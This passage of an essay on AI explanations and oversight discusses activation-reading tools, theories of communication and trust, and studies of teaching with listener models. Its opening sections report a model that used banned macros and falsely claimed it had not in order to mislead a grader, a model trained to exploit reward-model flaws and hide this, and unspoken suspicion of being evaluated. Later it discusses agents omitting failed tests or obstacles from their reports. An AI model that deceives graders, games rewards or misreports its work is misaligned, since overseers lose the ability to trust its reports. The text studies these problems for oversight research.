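The verbalizer's descriptions stayed readable mainly because of how the researchers prepared it and the reconstructor. Before the main training, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it which features a language model would use to predict what came next. Claude's summaries were short paragraphs with bold headings. The researchers trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries, which was enough for a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer kept the same style throughout the later training, and a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour also helped to keep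 its descriptions readable.

In some early runs without this preparation, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Even with the preparation, the writing steadily got worse. The descriptions are therefore readable because people wanted to read them and chose a starting point with that in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this choice introduces unknown biases, since it relied on Opus 4.5's guesses about what another model might be "thinking about".

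### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used the method to look for things that its models had not put into words. In one case, it told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions of its activations suggested that it was thinking about how someone would grade the work and saw the line as a way to mislead the grader. A maintainer who relied on the model's statement would have wrongly believed that it had followed the instruction.

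In another case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-running tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Attribution graphs, which do not depend on the verbalizer, supported this.

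Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more formal test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Earlier researchers had trained it on documents about an invented study of the flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit those flaws and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it tended to put chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved so oddly.

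With the autoencoder, the investigating agent could identify the cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The new method did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agent found, and it gave no benefit when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, where the invented study was easy to find. Autoencoders trained on a later layer of the model picked up particular odd behaviours but not the idea that connected them. Because the investigator was an AI, the test did not show how much a human overseer would have understood.

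### Errors in the descriptions

The verbalizer often makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the passage did not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than those about details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby points in the text were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

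These checks covered only what the verbalizer said about the text the model had read, because the researchers could compare that with the text itself. They can't look up what a model believes, so to test whether the descriptions could show that a model suspected it was being evaluated, they changed things that ought to affect that suspicion. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, for instance, the descriptions generally mentioned evaluation less often. On seven of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never expressed any in its writing. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

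Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". A description that merely sounded plausible probably would not have had this effect.

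The activation is a symptom, but the verbalizer's description of it is an interpretation, like a radiologist's report on a scan. The verbalizer might draw conclusions that go beyond what the activation contains, and it may be unable to put some of the information into words. The overseer no longer has to trust the model's account of itself, but she still has to trust the verbalizer.

### Is the reconstructor a listener?

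In one sense, the reconstructor is the verbalizer's listener. An explanation succeeds if the reconstructor can use it to produce the right numbers, and training shapes the verbalizer's writing to that end.

The resemblance to the rational speech act model is close. There, the speaker favours messages that raise the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the truth. Suppose we treat the reconstructor as a listener whose guesses about the activation follow a bell curve, centred on the numbers it produces and with a fixed spread σ. Then:

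ln P(activation | description) = constant − (squared error ÷ 2σ²)

A description that reduces the squared error therefore raises the probability this listener assigns to the true activation. The verbalizer's basic reward is the speaker's reward for being informative, with no penalty for producing the message.

But unlike the maintainer, the reconstructor began as a copy of the same model, so it shares much of that model's knowledge. It also has no hopes about the answer for a speaker to exploit, and flattery won't help it rebuild a list of numbers. This makes it a useful check on the verbalizer, but the verbalizer learns nothing from it about what a person would misunderstand.

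A description that helps the reconstructor might therefore be useless to a person. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor must have relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, which people can read too. The researchers think the two networks would probably develop a private code if training pushed them hard enough, although they have not seen this happen.

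### Listeners who check

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, reject the assumption made so far that a listener has to take cooperative speech on trust. They argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that communication would not have remained worthwhile without them. They compare communication to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but also watch where they are going, and the trust depends on everyone doing so.

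On their account, understanding a message and accepting it are separate. A speaker wants to inform her listener of something and wants him to recognise this, but he can recognise it without accepting what she says. The maintainer can understand that the agent is trying to convince her that ten minutes is too long, and still disagree.

Listeners check both the source and the content. A reliable source is competent and well-meaning, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who are. To check the content, listeners compare it with what they already believe. For example, if you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil, because hardly anyone becomes a doctor that young.

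Some messages, like Grice's photograph, are believable without a trustworthy source, while others, like his drawing, need one. Arguments fall in between. Grice noticed that someone who presents an argument expects her listener to accept the conclusion because of the premises, not because she said so. This was awkward for his definition of meaning, which required the listener's recognition of her intention to be part of his reason for believing her. Sperber and colleagues see no need for a sharp line between telling and showing, and point out that a logical proof is believable even if it comes from someone untrustworthy.

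A Gricean account can therefore describe an overseer who takes nothing on trust. For example, the agent could suggest the test with the revoked user. The maintainer has to understand the suggestion, but if the file opens, the agent's testimony has led her to a symptom of the fault that she can see for herself.

This reply works less well when she can't run such a test. Vigilance about content depends on what the listener already knows, and an overseer may know much less about the subject than the system does. Vigilance about the source is also difficult. Sperber and colleagues report that even trained people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. An agent could also choose true, checkable evidence that gives a false impression overall.

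Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. A person caught misleading others may damage their reputation. Developers could try to give an AI system a similar incentive by penalising false explanations in training. But they can penalise only the falsehoods they detect, so they might also train the system to produce falsehoods they can't detect.

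Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that vigilance is a built-in part of communication. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu (2024), in *Communication*, describe the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that we normally believe what people tell us as directly as we believe what we see, and examine it critically only in special circumstances. An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to support this. They taught people supposed facts about words in the Hopi language and told them which were false. People who were distracted when told a statement was false tended to remember it as true. But Sperber and colleagues note that the participants had no reason to care about Hopi words, and that the effect disappeared in later experiments in which it mattered whether a statement was false. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu also think the way young children adjust their trust is evidence against Millikan's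 view.

The disagreement matters for designing oversight. If Millikan is right, a busy maintainer will tend to believe the agent unless something prompts her to check, so her tools should prompt her. If Sperber and colleagues are right, she will already be on guard, at least when she can see that the decision matters, and will mainly need something to check the agent's claims against.

### Evidence still needs a reader

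Spots can mean measles even if nobody knows it, but they are useful only to someone who knows what measles looks like. Similarly, an activation is a long list of numbers that the maintainer can't interpret. Even after a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into features, a person or another model usually has to work out what each feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

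Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates explanations for ordinary people, such as a doctor or a patient, from explanations for the researchers who study a system. Both must be in terms a human can understand. He focuses on the researchers and argues that they need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might be active because the system represents "kill humans" or because it represents "don't kill humans". The researchers also need to know whether the system treats a statement as a belief, a goal or something it is supposing for the sake of argument. If a feature for stale permissions is active while the agent reads a change, the agent may have found a fault, or it may have considered one and ruled it out.

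Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar states. Even for one code review, a complete log could be far too long for the maintainer to read, and much of it would concern things she already knows. Someone would have to pick out the entries that bear on her decision and put them in words she understands, which requires knowing something about her. But a colleague or a separate program could do this instead of the agent whose verdict she is checking.

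## Whether an AI system can be a speaker in Grice's sense, and whether that matters

A thought log would record what the agent represents, whether or not the agent meant anyone to know it. The agent's comment on a change seems different, because the agent writes it for the maintainer. But on Grice's account, a speaker means something only if they intend to affect a listener and intend the listener to recognise that intention. If language models have no such intentions, his theory may not apply to their explanations.

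### The argument that a model's words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that text from systems such as ChatGPT does not even have a literal meaning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone could interpret a string of words in many ways, and nothing in the string itself settles which is correct.
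2. What settles it on a particular occasion is, at least in part, what the producer of the string intended.
3. If the producer had no such intention, the string therefore has no literal meaning.
4. Language models do not have the necessary intentions.
5. Their outputs therefore have no literal meaning.

To support the second step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window. Everyone else can see what it is, but she takes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she has said something false, because she meant the animal. They add that conventions alone can't determine what a speaker says, since the speaker has to be following one set of conventions and not another. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain.

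Sita does not have to think about any of this. If her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", that connection counts as an implicit intention. So the fourth step has to be that language models lack even implicit intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model breaks text into fragments and gives "bat" the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. Its training also teaches it only to predict the next fragment.

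The point about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a modern model then recalculates the numbers for each word based on the words around it, so "racket" near "tennis" gets different numbers from "racket" near "din". Internal states like these also affect what a model writes. Anthropic's researchers changed the end of a model's rhyme by altering its activations.

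Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different word meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistical patterns as English, a model trained on that text would give the same outputs, so the meanings would have made no difference. But it is hard to see how such people could live in our world and write the same sentences, since most of what they wrote would be false or useless to them. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that what words mean affects where people use them, so a model could learn something about meanings from those patterns.

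The way developers train a model doesn't settle whether it has intentions either. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, suggests that a network trained only to predict text might develop other goals, such as working out what writers were trying to communicate, because that would help it predict their next words. Bonard does not claim that this has happened. To find out, he proposes listing the mental capacities that human communication requires, according to our best theories, and then testing AI systems for each one.

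The test results that Bonard reviewed came from models of 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting problem with the method is that a system can pass a test for the wrong reasons. Bonard adapts an old thought experiment about a robot that talks just as a particular person would, but only by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Bonard concludes that the tests must examine the processing between question and answer, which could include measuring a network's internals.

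### Meaning that nobody intended

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that their words need them. They set out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbots' text is meaningful.
- Text is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

They reject the second claim because people often say things they did not intend. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say "rats". The sentence is then false, not meaningless, and would be marked wrong in a quiz. On their account, a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that produced it selected that word and the word has the right history of earlier use. A language model can meet both conditions, but the wind cannot, even if it blows sand into the shape of a word. They compare a chatbot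 to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it does not intend to follow the rules.

The slip of the tongue shows that a sentence can mean something its speaker did not intend. But the person in the quiz was at least trying to speak English, so only the comparison with chess is left to support the further claim that a sentence can have meaning with no intentions behind it at all.

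Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using two older theories. Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into those who know the thing named directly, and so can add to what a community associates with the name, and those who only use what others have passed on. Everyone alive today is in the second group for Aristotle, yet we can still talk about him. Grindrod thinks language models are in that position with every name. In Ruth Millikan's theory, a word gets its meaning from the function that explains why people keep using it, regardless of what the person using it now has in mind.

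Even if these accounts are right, they establish less than Grice's theory requires. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean, and Grindrod sets implicature aside. A sentence can also have a meaning without being reliable. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT said it had read every word, and quoted lines she had not written. Those statements can be false only if they mean something.

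### Intending and tracking

The dispute makes little difference to how the maintainer should read the agent's comment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from chatbots. They think readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it a meaning they call "ersatz". If a chatbot lists the bat as a flying mammal, readers take "bat" to mean the animal, because the other meaning would make the claim irrelevant and obviously false. The maintainer can interpret the comment about stale permissions in the same way, then test it with a user whose access has been revoked.

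She might lose one reason for believing the comment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if a model asserts nothing, its output isn't testimony, and they leave open what would then justify relying on it. She could treat the agent as an instrument and rely on it as far as its track record warrants. She should want to see that record even if the agent can testify, because sincere testimony can still be mistaken.

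For an overseer, a more useful question is whether the agent has an internal state that tracks what she knows and changes what it writes. Suppose she wrongly believes in the one-minute recheck and mentions it. Her mistake changes the agent's activations, and that change causes the agent to tell her in its next comment that there is no recheck. That state is a listener model, but it might still not be a communicative intention. On the usual view, such an intention commits the speaker to an outcome and has to work through the listener's recognition of the intention.

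A thought experiment from Stone and Stojnić suggests that tracking could be enough for understanding to transfer. They imagine the same conversation coming from a hidden team of people, from a program that stitches together passages of existing text, and from a language model. The user has the same experience each time. They use the example to argue about meaning, but it also applies to learning. A speaker's intention can affect what the maintainer learns only through the words she reads or her beliefs about their source. If both are the same, she should learn the same amount.

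Once the maintainer can work out for herself why storing permissions for thirty seconds is also unsafe, her ability to do so no longer depends on what the agent intended. Grice's drawing may seem to count against this, but it concerns belief rather than ability, since Mr X believes what the drawing shows only if he thinks somebody is informing him.

A stronger objection is that intentions persist. A teacher who intends a pupil to understand will notice a blank look and try again, while a system that only reacts to cues might stop after one correction. Over a long conversation, this difference could greatly affect what the maintainer learns. But it would do so by changing what the agent writes, so researchers could test for it by seeing whether the agent checks her understanding and tries another approach when she is still confused. An agent that reliably did this would have the part of an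 intention that helps her learn, even if philosophers did not call it an intention.

What the state tracks also matters. Stone and Stojnić point out that training rewards a chatbot according to what paid raters prefer overall, not what the current user believes. A state that tracked what the maintainer would like to hear could change the agent's comments as much as one that tracked her mistakes, without teaching her anything.

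Intentions, or something like them, matter more when an explanation fails. If the agent left out a serious fault by oversight, the maintainer could still trust most of its other comments. If it left the fault out because keeping her unaware served its goal, she would have reason to doubt everything else it had told her. To tell these cases apart, she needs evidence about what caused the omission, but she doesn't need to decide whether that cause counts as an intention.

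### Explaining without revealing anything inside

The sociologist Elena Esposito argues in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023) that an explanation doesn't have to reveal the explainer's inner workings. She draws on Niklas Luhmann's theory that communication never transfers a thought from one person to another. Instead, each person builds their own understanding from what the other says. People usually explain their decisions afterwards, and they reveal nothing about their neurons and only as much of their thinking as they choose. Esposito thinks a machine's explanation can work in the same way, by redescribing what the machine did in terms that answer the user's question. It succeeds if the user understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate".

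This is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to contest a decision. A loan applicant can dispute the reason a bank gives for refusing them, whether or not that reason matches the computation. The maintainer can likewise argue with the agent about stale permissions.

The standard is too weak when she wants to know how the agent decides. Suppose it rejects every change containing the word "cache" and explains each rejection with a sensible paragraph about stale permissions. She can respond, object and elaborate, and may learn something true about permissions. But she will wrongly expect the agent to approve a harmless change that caches display names, and to catch a dangerous change that stores permissions without using the word.

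Esposito accepts that the information in an explanation will usually differ from what the machine used, and says that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the machine's results well. She also thinks it is a double standard to demand an account of a machine's inner processes when we accept rationalisations from people. But we do not always accept them from people, since an auditor who hears a good reason for a payment, for example, still asks to see the invoice.

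### What people infer from silence

People seem to apply Grice's maxims to machines whether or not the machines intend anything. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021) recorded 23 people talking to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in 2019. They rated its responses from one to five and often explained their ratings. One participant who asked about different kinds of bananas heard only about red bananas, rated the answer a two, and said there should have been three or four kinds.

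The participants were much less bothered by too much information or by false information. One gave a five to an answer that read out a whole paragraph of Wikipedia. The researchers found only seven responses in 2,279 exchanges that broke the maxim of quality, and these averaged 4.71. One person in the Seattle area gave a five to the claim that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours' drive away. Participants also disliked suggestions from Alexa that they had not asked for. That could be awkward for an overseer, who needs an agent to volunteer bad news, though people may well feel differently about warnings.

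The study was small, and Amazon's own researchers ran it and decided which responses broke a maxim. Still, the banana example suggests that people notice missing information when they can see the gap, which they can't when a report leaves out a failed test.

More recent studies have found that people read things into AI explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people on four types of explanation. Some of the easiest types to understand were especially likely to lead people to infer things the explanations did not show, and people were overconfident in these inferences.

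In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI system that assessed applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation did not contain what participants wanted to know, they often assumed something about how it worked and inferred an answer from that. More explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. In an online study with 316 people, a chatbot helped participants recognise unsupported conclusions. It told them what the explanation could not show and why, then gave them one that answered their question.

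Neither study tested whether people were reasoning as Grice described. A person who follows the maxim of relation will assume that an explanation given in reply to a question answers it, but people may also overestimate how much they have understood.

The same habit can mislead the maintainer. Suppose the agent approves a change and reports that it has run the tests and reviewed the code for permissions. Both statements are true, but one of the 40 tests failed because a revoked user could still open a file. She might reason as follows:

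1. The agent ran the tests, so it knows whether any of them failed.
2. A failed test would matter to my decision, and the agent can tell that it would.
3. A cooperative reviewer would therefore have mentioned one.
4. The agent did not mention one, so no test failed.

Accounts on which a model's words have their ordinary meaning do not help here, because the agent said nothing about the failed test. If the agent has no communicative intentions, its silence does not implicate anything in Grice's sense either, but the maintainer is likely to draw the conclusion anyway.

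She could be justified in drawing it without assuming that the agent intends anything. A silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no smoke, provided that the alarm works. The agent's silence is good evidence if it nearly always mentions failed tests. Suppose that 10% of changes fail a test, that the agent never reports a failure that did not happen, and that it mentions a share *m* of the real ones. Then:

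P(a test failed | silence) = 0.1 × (1 − *m*) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − *m*) + 0.9]

| Share of failures the agent mentions | Chance that a test failed, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 10% |

The maintainer who trusts the agent to follow the maxims in effect assumes that it mentions every failure. If it mentions only half of them, about one in 19 of the reports that mention no failure hides a failed test. The share of failures mentioned can also fall when a developer updates a model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles more often than their predecessor in two tests, and an overseer could not have told this from the reports alone.

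The findings of Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi suggest that reports should state what they do not cover. The maintainer could require each report to state how many tests passed, how many failed and how many could not run. The agent could then hide a failure only by giving a false number, and the maintainer could check the numbers against the test log.

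## Whether modelling the listener improves what the listener learns

The maintainer could learn what happened to one change from counts of passed and failed tests, but they would not make her better at judging the next. Kim and colleagues argue that explainers need a model of their listener. If they are right, she should learn more from an agent that has a model of what she understands and what she has got wrong. Some of the most direct tests of this idea involve people teaching other people.

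### Teachers who know what pupils get wrong

A teacher can know a subject well without knowing how pupils misunderstand it. *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning*, a study of 181 American middle-school science teachers and 9,556 of their pupils, measured these two kinds of knowledge separately.

In *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert describe a study they worked on. Teachers and pupils answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions, and the teachers also guessed which wrong answer pupils would choose most often. One question asked what happens to the wax when a candle burns. Only 17% of pupils knew that it turns into invisible gases, while 59% thought it all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder.

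Twelve of the 20 questions had a dominant wrong answer, chosen by at least half of the pupils who got the question wrong. Teachers answered these questions correctly 82.5% of the time but identified the dominant wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. Pupils made what Sadler and Sonnert call medium gains over the year if their teacher knew both the right answer and the dominant wrong one, and low gains if the teacher knew only the right answer. On the other eight questions, which had no dominant wrong answer, pupils made high gains as long as the teacher knew the right answer. "High", "medium" and "low" are relative here, since the average score rose only from 37.7% to 42.9%.

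The study can't prove that knowing pupils' mistakes caused the extra learning. The researchers allowed for pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores, but a teacher who spends a lot of time discussing a topic may both discover what pupils get wrong and teach the topic better. General teaching ability probably doesn't fully explain the result, though, because a teacher's grasp of electrical circuits, and of pupils' mistakes about them, had little to do with how well that teacher's pupils learned about chemical reactions. *The impact of high school life science teachers' subject matter knowledge* (Chen, Sonnert and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern among older pupils studying biology.

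About 27% of the pupils got fewer than half of four simple reading and mathematics questions right. This group made no significant progress on the twelve questions with a popular wrong answer, whether or not their teacher knew the common mistakes. They may have found the questions too hard to read, or they may not have tried.

The teachers' knowledge is a stock listener model because it describes pupils in general. The study therefore supports giving an explainer a good stock model, but it does not show how much a model of the individual listener would add.

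### Tutors who miss their pupils' mistakes

A private tutor can watch one pupil closely, so he should be able to form a more individual picture. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, tested how much tutors notice. Eleven biology and nursing undergraduates taught 22 eighth-grade pupils about blood circulation. Twice in each session, the pupil drew blood's path through the body while the tutor drew what he thought the pupil believed. Because some equipment failed, only 15 of the 22 pairs produced usable data.

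When a pupil lacked a piece of correct knowledge, the tutor noticed 63% of the time, but tutors noticed only 7% of the false ideas that pupils revealed.

Jeong and colleagues also sorted the pupils' overall pictures of the circulation into seven types. Tutors identified the type correctly 82% of the time when the pupil had the most accurate one, but only 15% of the time when the pupil had any other. They tended to assume that pupils had understood, attributing the most accurate picture to them in 77% of cases. The percentages imply that pupils had it in about 57% of cases, so a tutor who ignored the pupil and always assumed the most accurate picture would have been right slightly more often than the real tutors, who were right 53% of the time.

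These tutors were beginners, and there were few of them. But *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective* (Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl, 2006) cites a later study by Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) in which tutors also overestimated what pupils correctly understood and underestimated how much the pupils had got wrong.

Pupils learn more from teachers who know the common mistakes, but a tutor rarely discovers a pupil's mistakes just by talking to him. These findings are compatible because a teacher can learn the common mistakes from years of marking or from published research, while a tutor has to detect a particular mistake during the lesson, often from a pupil who doesn't know he has made one.

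Even so, one-to-one tutoring generally works better than classroom teaching. If tutors diagnose so badly, accurate listener models can't be the main reason. Nückles and colleagues review evidence that pupils benefit most from tutoring when they take an active part, and that tutors' explanations often add little. This may be because explanations matter less than the pupil's own work, or because tutors don't know what their pupils need. If tutors lack that knowledge, giving it to them should make their explanations more useful.

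### True, false and no information

In *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004) supplied such information to experts in an experiment with 60 pairs of people. Advanced computer science students acted as the experts on a typed helpdesk. Their clients, who studied psychology or the humanities, sent them six questions, such as why a printer was printing only one part of a web page and how to fix it. The clients could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked.

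All the clients had taken a test beforehand. One group of experts saw four ratings based on the client's real results, for general knowledge of computers, knowledge of the internet, and understanding of two technical terms relevant to the current question. A second group saw no ratings, and a third saw ratings drawn at random from other clients' results. If ratings helped only by reminding experts that they were writing for a beginner, the random ones should have helped as well.

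| What the expert saw | Client's average gain in knowledge (out of 3) | Follow-up questions per client |
|---|---|---|
| True ratings | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| No ratings | 0.99 | 4.35 |
| Random ratings | 0.80 | 4.70 |

True ratings helped and random ones did not, so the experts must have used the information in the ratings. The advantage of true ratings over none was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for so little information. Part of that advantage arose because clients whose experts saw true ratings began with slightly lower scores. Their final average was 1.97, compared with 1.66 for clients whose experts saw none.

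The main statistical test Wittwer and colleagues reported compared true ratings with random ones (p < .01). A calculation from their averages and standard deviations suggests that the difference in gains between true ratings and no ratings was also significant (p ≈ .02). The difference between no ratings and random ones could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .4). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a correct listener model helps, but not that an incorrect one is worse than having none.

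The experts who saw no ratings did have some idea of their listener, because they knew they were advising a layperson and could read what the client wrote. The experiment compares a generic model of the listener with one that includes four facts about the individual. It also tests whether clients' questions can replace a listener model. Clients whose experts saw no ratings asked twice as many follow-up questions and still learned less. People might ask more questions in speech, where asking takes less effort than typing.

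In the final test, the clients answered without help the same six questions that the experts had already answered for them. Because the cases were not new, the gains do not meet the earlier definition of transfer of understanding.

### Facts learned and facts applied

Nückles and colleagues did test new cases. Thirty advanced psychology students each tutored a first-year student on depression and phobias by typed message. Half the tutors saw whether their pupil's knowledge was low, moderate or high, both in general and on the theory and two concepts under discussion.

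| Test after tutoring | Tutor saw ratings | Tutor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on the concepts (out of 10) | 6.87 | 6.87 |
| Applying the theories to new cases | 86% | 63% |
| False beliefs in answers about the new cases | 1.13 | 4.11 |

Both groups did equally well on the multiple-choice test, which asked, for example, what "internal attribution" means. They differed, by more than a standard deviation, only when pupils had to apply what they had learned, for instance by explaining how a woman called Elke came to be afraid of flying. A researcher who tested only the concepts would have concluded that the ratings made no difference to learning.

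The maintainer might likewise be able to explain why stored permissions go out of date but still approve a change that stores them for thirty seconds.

Each group had only 15 pairs, so the true effect could be much smaller. Nückles and colleagues also had no group with random ratings, so their tutors might have been more attentive just because they had something to look at. The helpdesk experiment makes that explanation less likely.

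Both experiments used a simple model of the listener. The ratings came from a short test, so the explainers did not have to work them out, and no rating identified a particular false belief. The tutors' pupils still ended up with far fewer false beliefs. An explainer may therefore be able to help people a lot without inferring exactly what they believe, provided that somebody gives it a rough but correct account of what they know. For the maintainer, that account could come from a ten-minute quiz on permissions and caching before she starts work with the agent.

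The ratings do have to be roughly accurate. Nückles and colleagues describe another experiment by the same team, in which some experts saw ratings that overestimated or underestimated their client's knowledge. In both cases, clients learned less and asked more questions than when the expert had accurate ratings. An explainer that doesn't know how much its listener knows therefore can't safely treat everyone as a beginner. This fits the finding that material written for novices can hold back people who know more.

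### When the teacher and student are both language models

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, ran an early test in which one language model taught another. In their main experiments, the student had to answer questions that required it to combine several facts. The teacher could explain only a certain share of them, so it had to choose which. It ranked them by an estimate of how much its help would improve the student's answer:

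expected benefit = student's confidence in the right answer with the teacher's explanation − its confidence with its own explanation

The teacher predicted both numbers from a few examples of how the student had answered with and without help. Suppose it predicts that its explanation will raise the student's confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 on one question and from 0.30 to 0.80 on another. The expected benefits are 0.05 and 0.50, so the teacher explains the second question.

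When the teacher could explain only 20% of the questions, choosing them in this way improved the student's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. Accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions and fell to 63% when it explained them all, because some of its explanations were wrong. The listener model thus also helped the teacher decide which questions to leave unexplained. A teacher that knew the student's real confidence could have brought accuracy to 76% by explaining only 20% of the questions, so the listener model was far from perfect.

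These figures come from tests in which the teacher had the correct answers. When it had to rely on its own answers, the improvement at 20% was only about 2 points, although a much stronger teacher improved a weak student's accuracy by up to 5 points (p = .02). An agent reviewing code is closer to a teacher relying on its own answers, because nobody gives it the correct verdicts.

Saha and colleagues also showed the teacher examples of human explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes, so that it would tailor its own explanations to the student. This added about 2 points. With the stronger teacher, the gain was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .09). The listener model was therefore much more clearly useful for deciding what to explain than for deciding how to explain it. The agent faces a similar choice about what to explain when it uses twenty technical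 terms and has room to gloss only ten.

A further experiment tested whether the student could later answer new questions without help. Over five rounds, the teacher added explained examples to the student's instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when the examples had no explanations. This is transfer of understanding in a language model, but Saha and colleagues did not compare these explanations with ones from a teacher that had no model of the student, so we can't tell what modelling the student contributed to the gain.

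The teacher could also use its listener model to do harm. When the teacher started with the questions where it expected an explanation to help least, the student did no better than guessing by the time 60% of the questions had been explained. In a separate test, giving the teacher examples of false explanations to imitate lowered the student's accuracy by about 2 points. The larger drop came from the teacher's choice of questions, which it based on the same estimate that had made it helpful. The student relied on every explanation it received, whereas a person might have checked some.

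### Training models to reason about minds

The teacher in that study had information about a particular student. Researchers have also tried to make models better at reasoning about minds in general, hoping this will help the models interact better with anyone. They usually measure this ability, called theory of mind, with short stories. For example, someone moves an object while Sally is out of the room, and the model has to choose where Sally will look for it.

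Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, published in May 2026, tested whether methods that raise scores on such stories also help users. They adapted four methods to conversation:

- Foresee and Reflect, a prompt that has the model think about what may happen next before it replies
- Perspective Taking, a prompt that has it consider what the other person knows
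- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example questions and answers about mental states
- reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answering such questions correctly

The researchers applied all four methods to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. The methods improved both models' scores on existing tests of theory of mind. The modified models then held conversations with simulated users who needed help with questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The score for these conversations is the percentage of questions for which the conversation ended in the right answer.

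| Method | Change for GPT-4o (83.18% unmodified) | Change for Llama-3.1-8B (71.38% unmodified) |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee and Reflect | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Perspective Taking | −0.55 | −1.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.13 | −1.76 |
| Reinforcement learning | not tested | −0.57 |

None of the methods significantly improved results in any subject, in writing code, or in editing documents. Among the subjects, the only significant change was a fall of 6.55 points in physics, for the version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning.

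Results were better in conversations about emotional problems, which Gong and colleagues scored for qualities such as empathy and listening. With either prompt, GPT-4o's overall score on one set of conversations rose from 7.37 to 7.58. Perspective Taking also helped Llama a little. But supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning significantly lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct, by up to 0.40 points.

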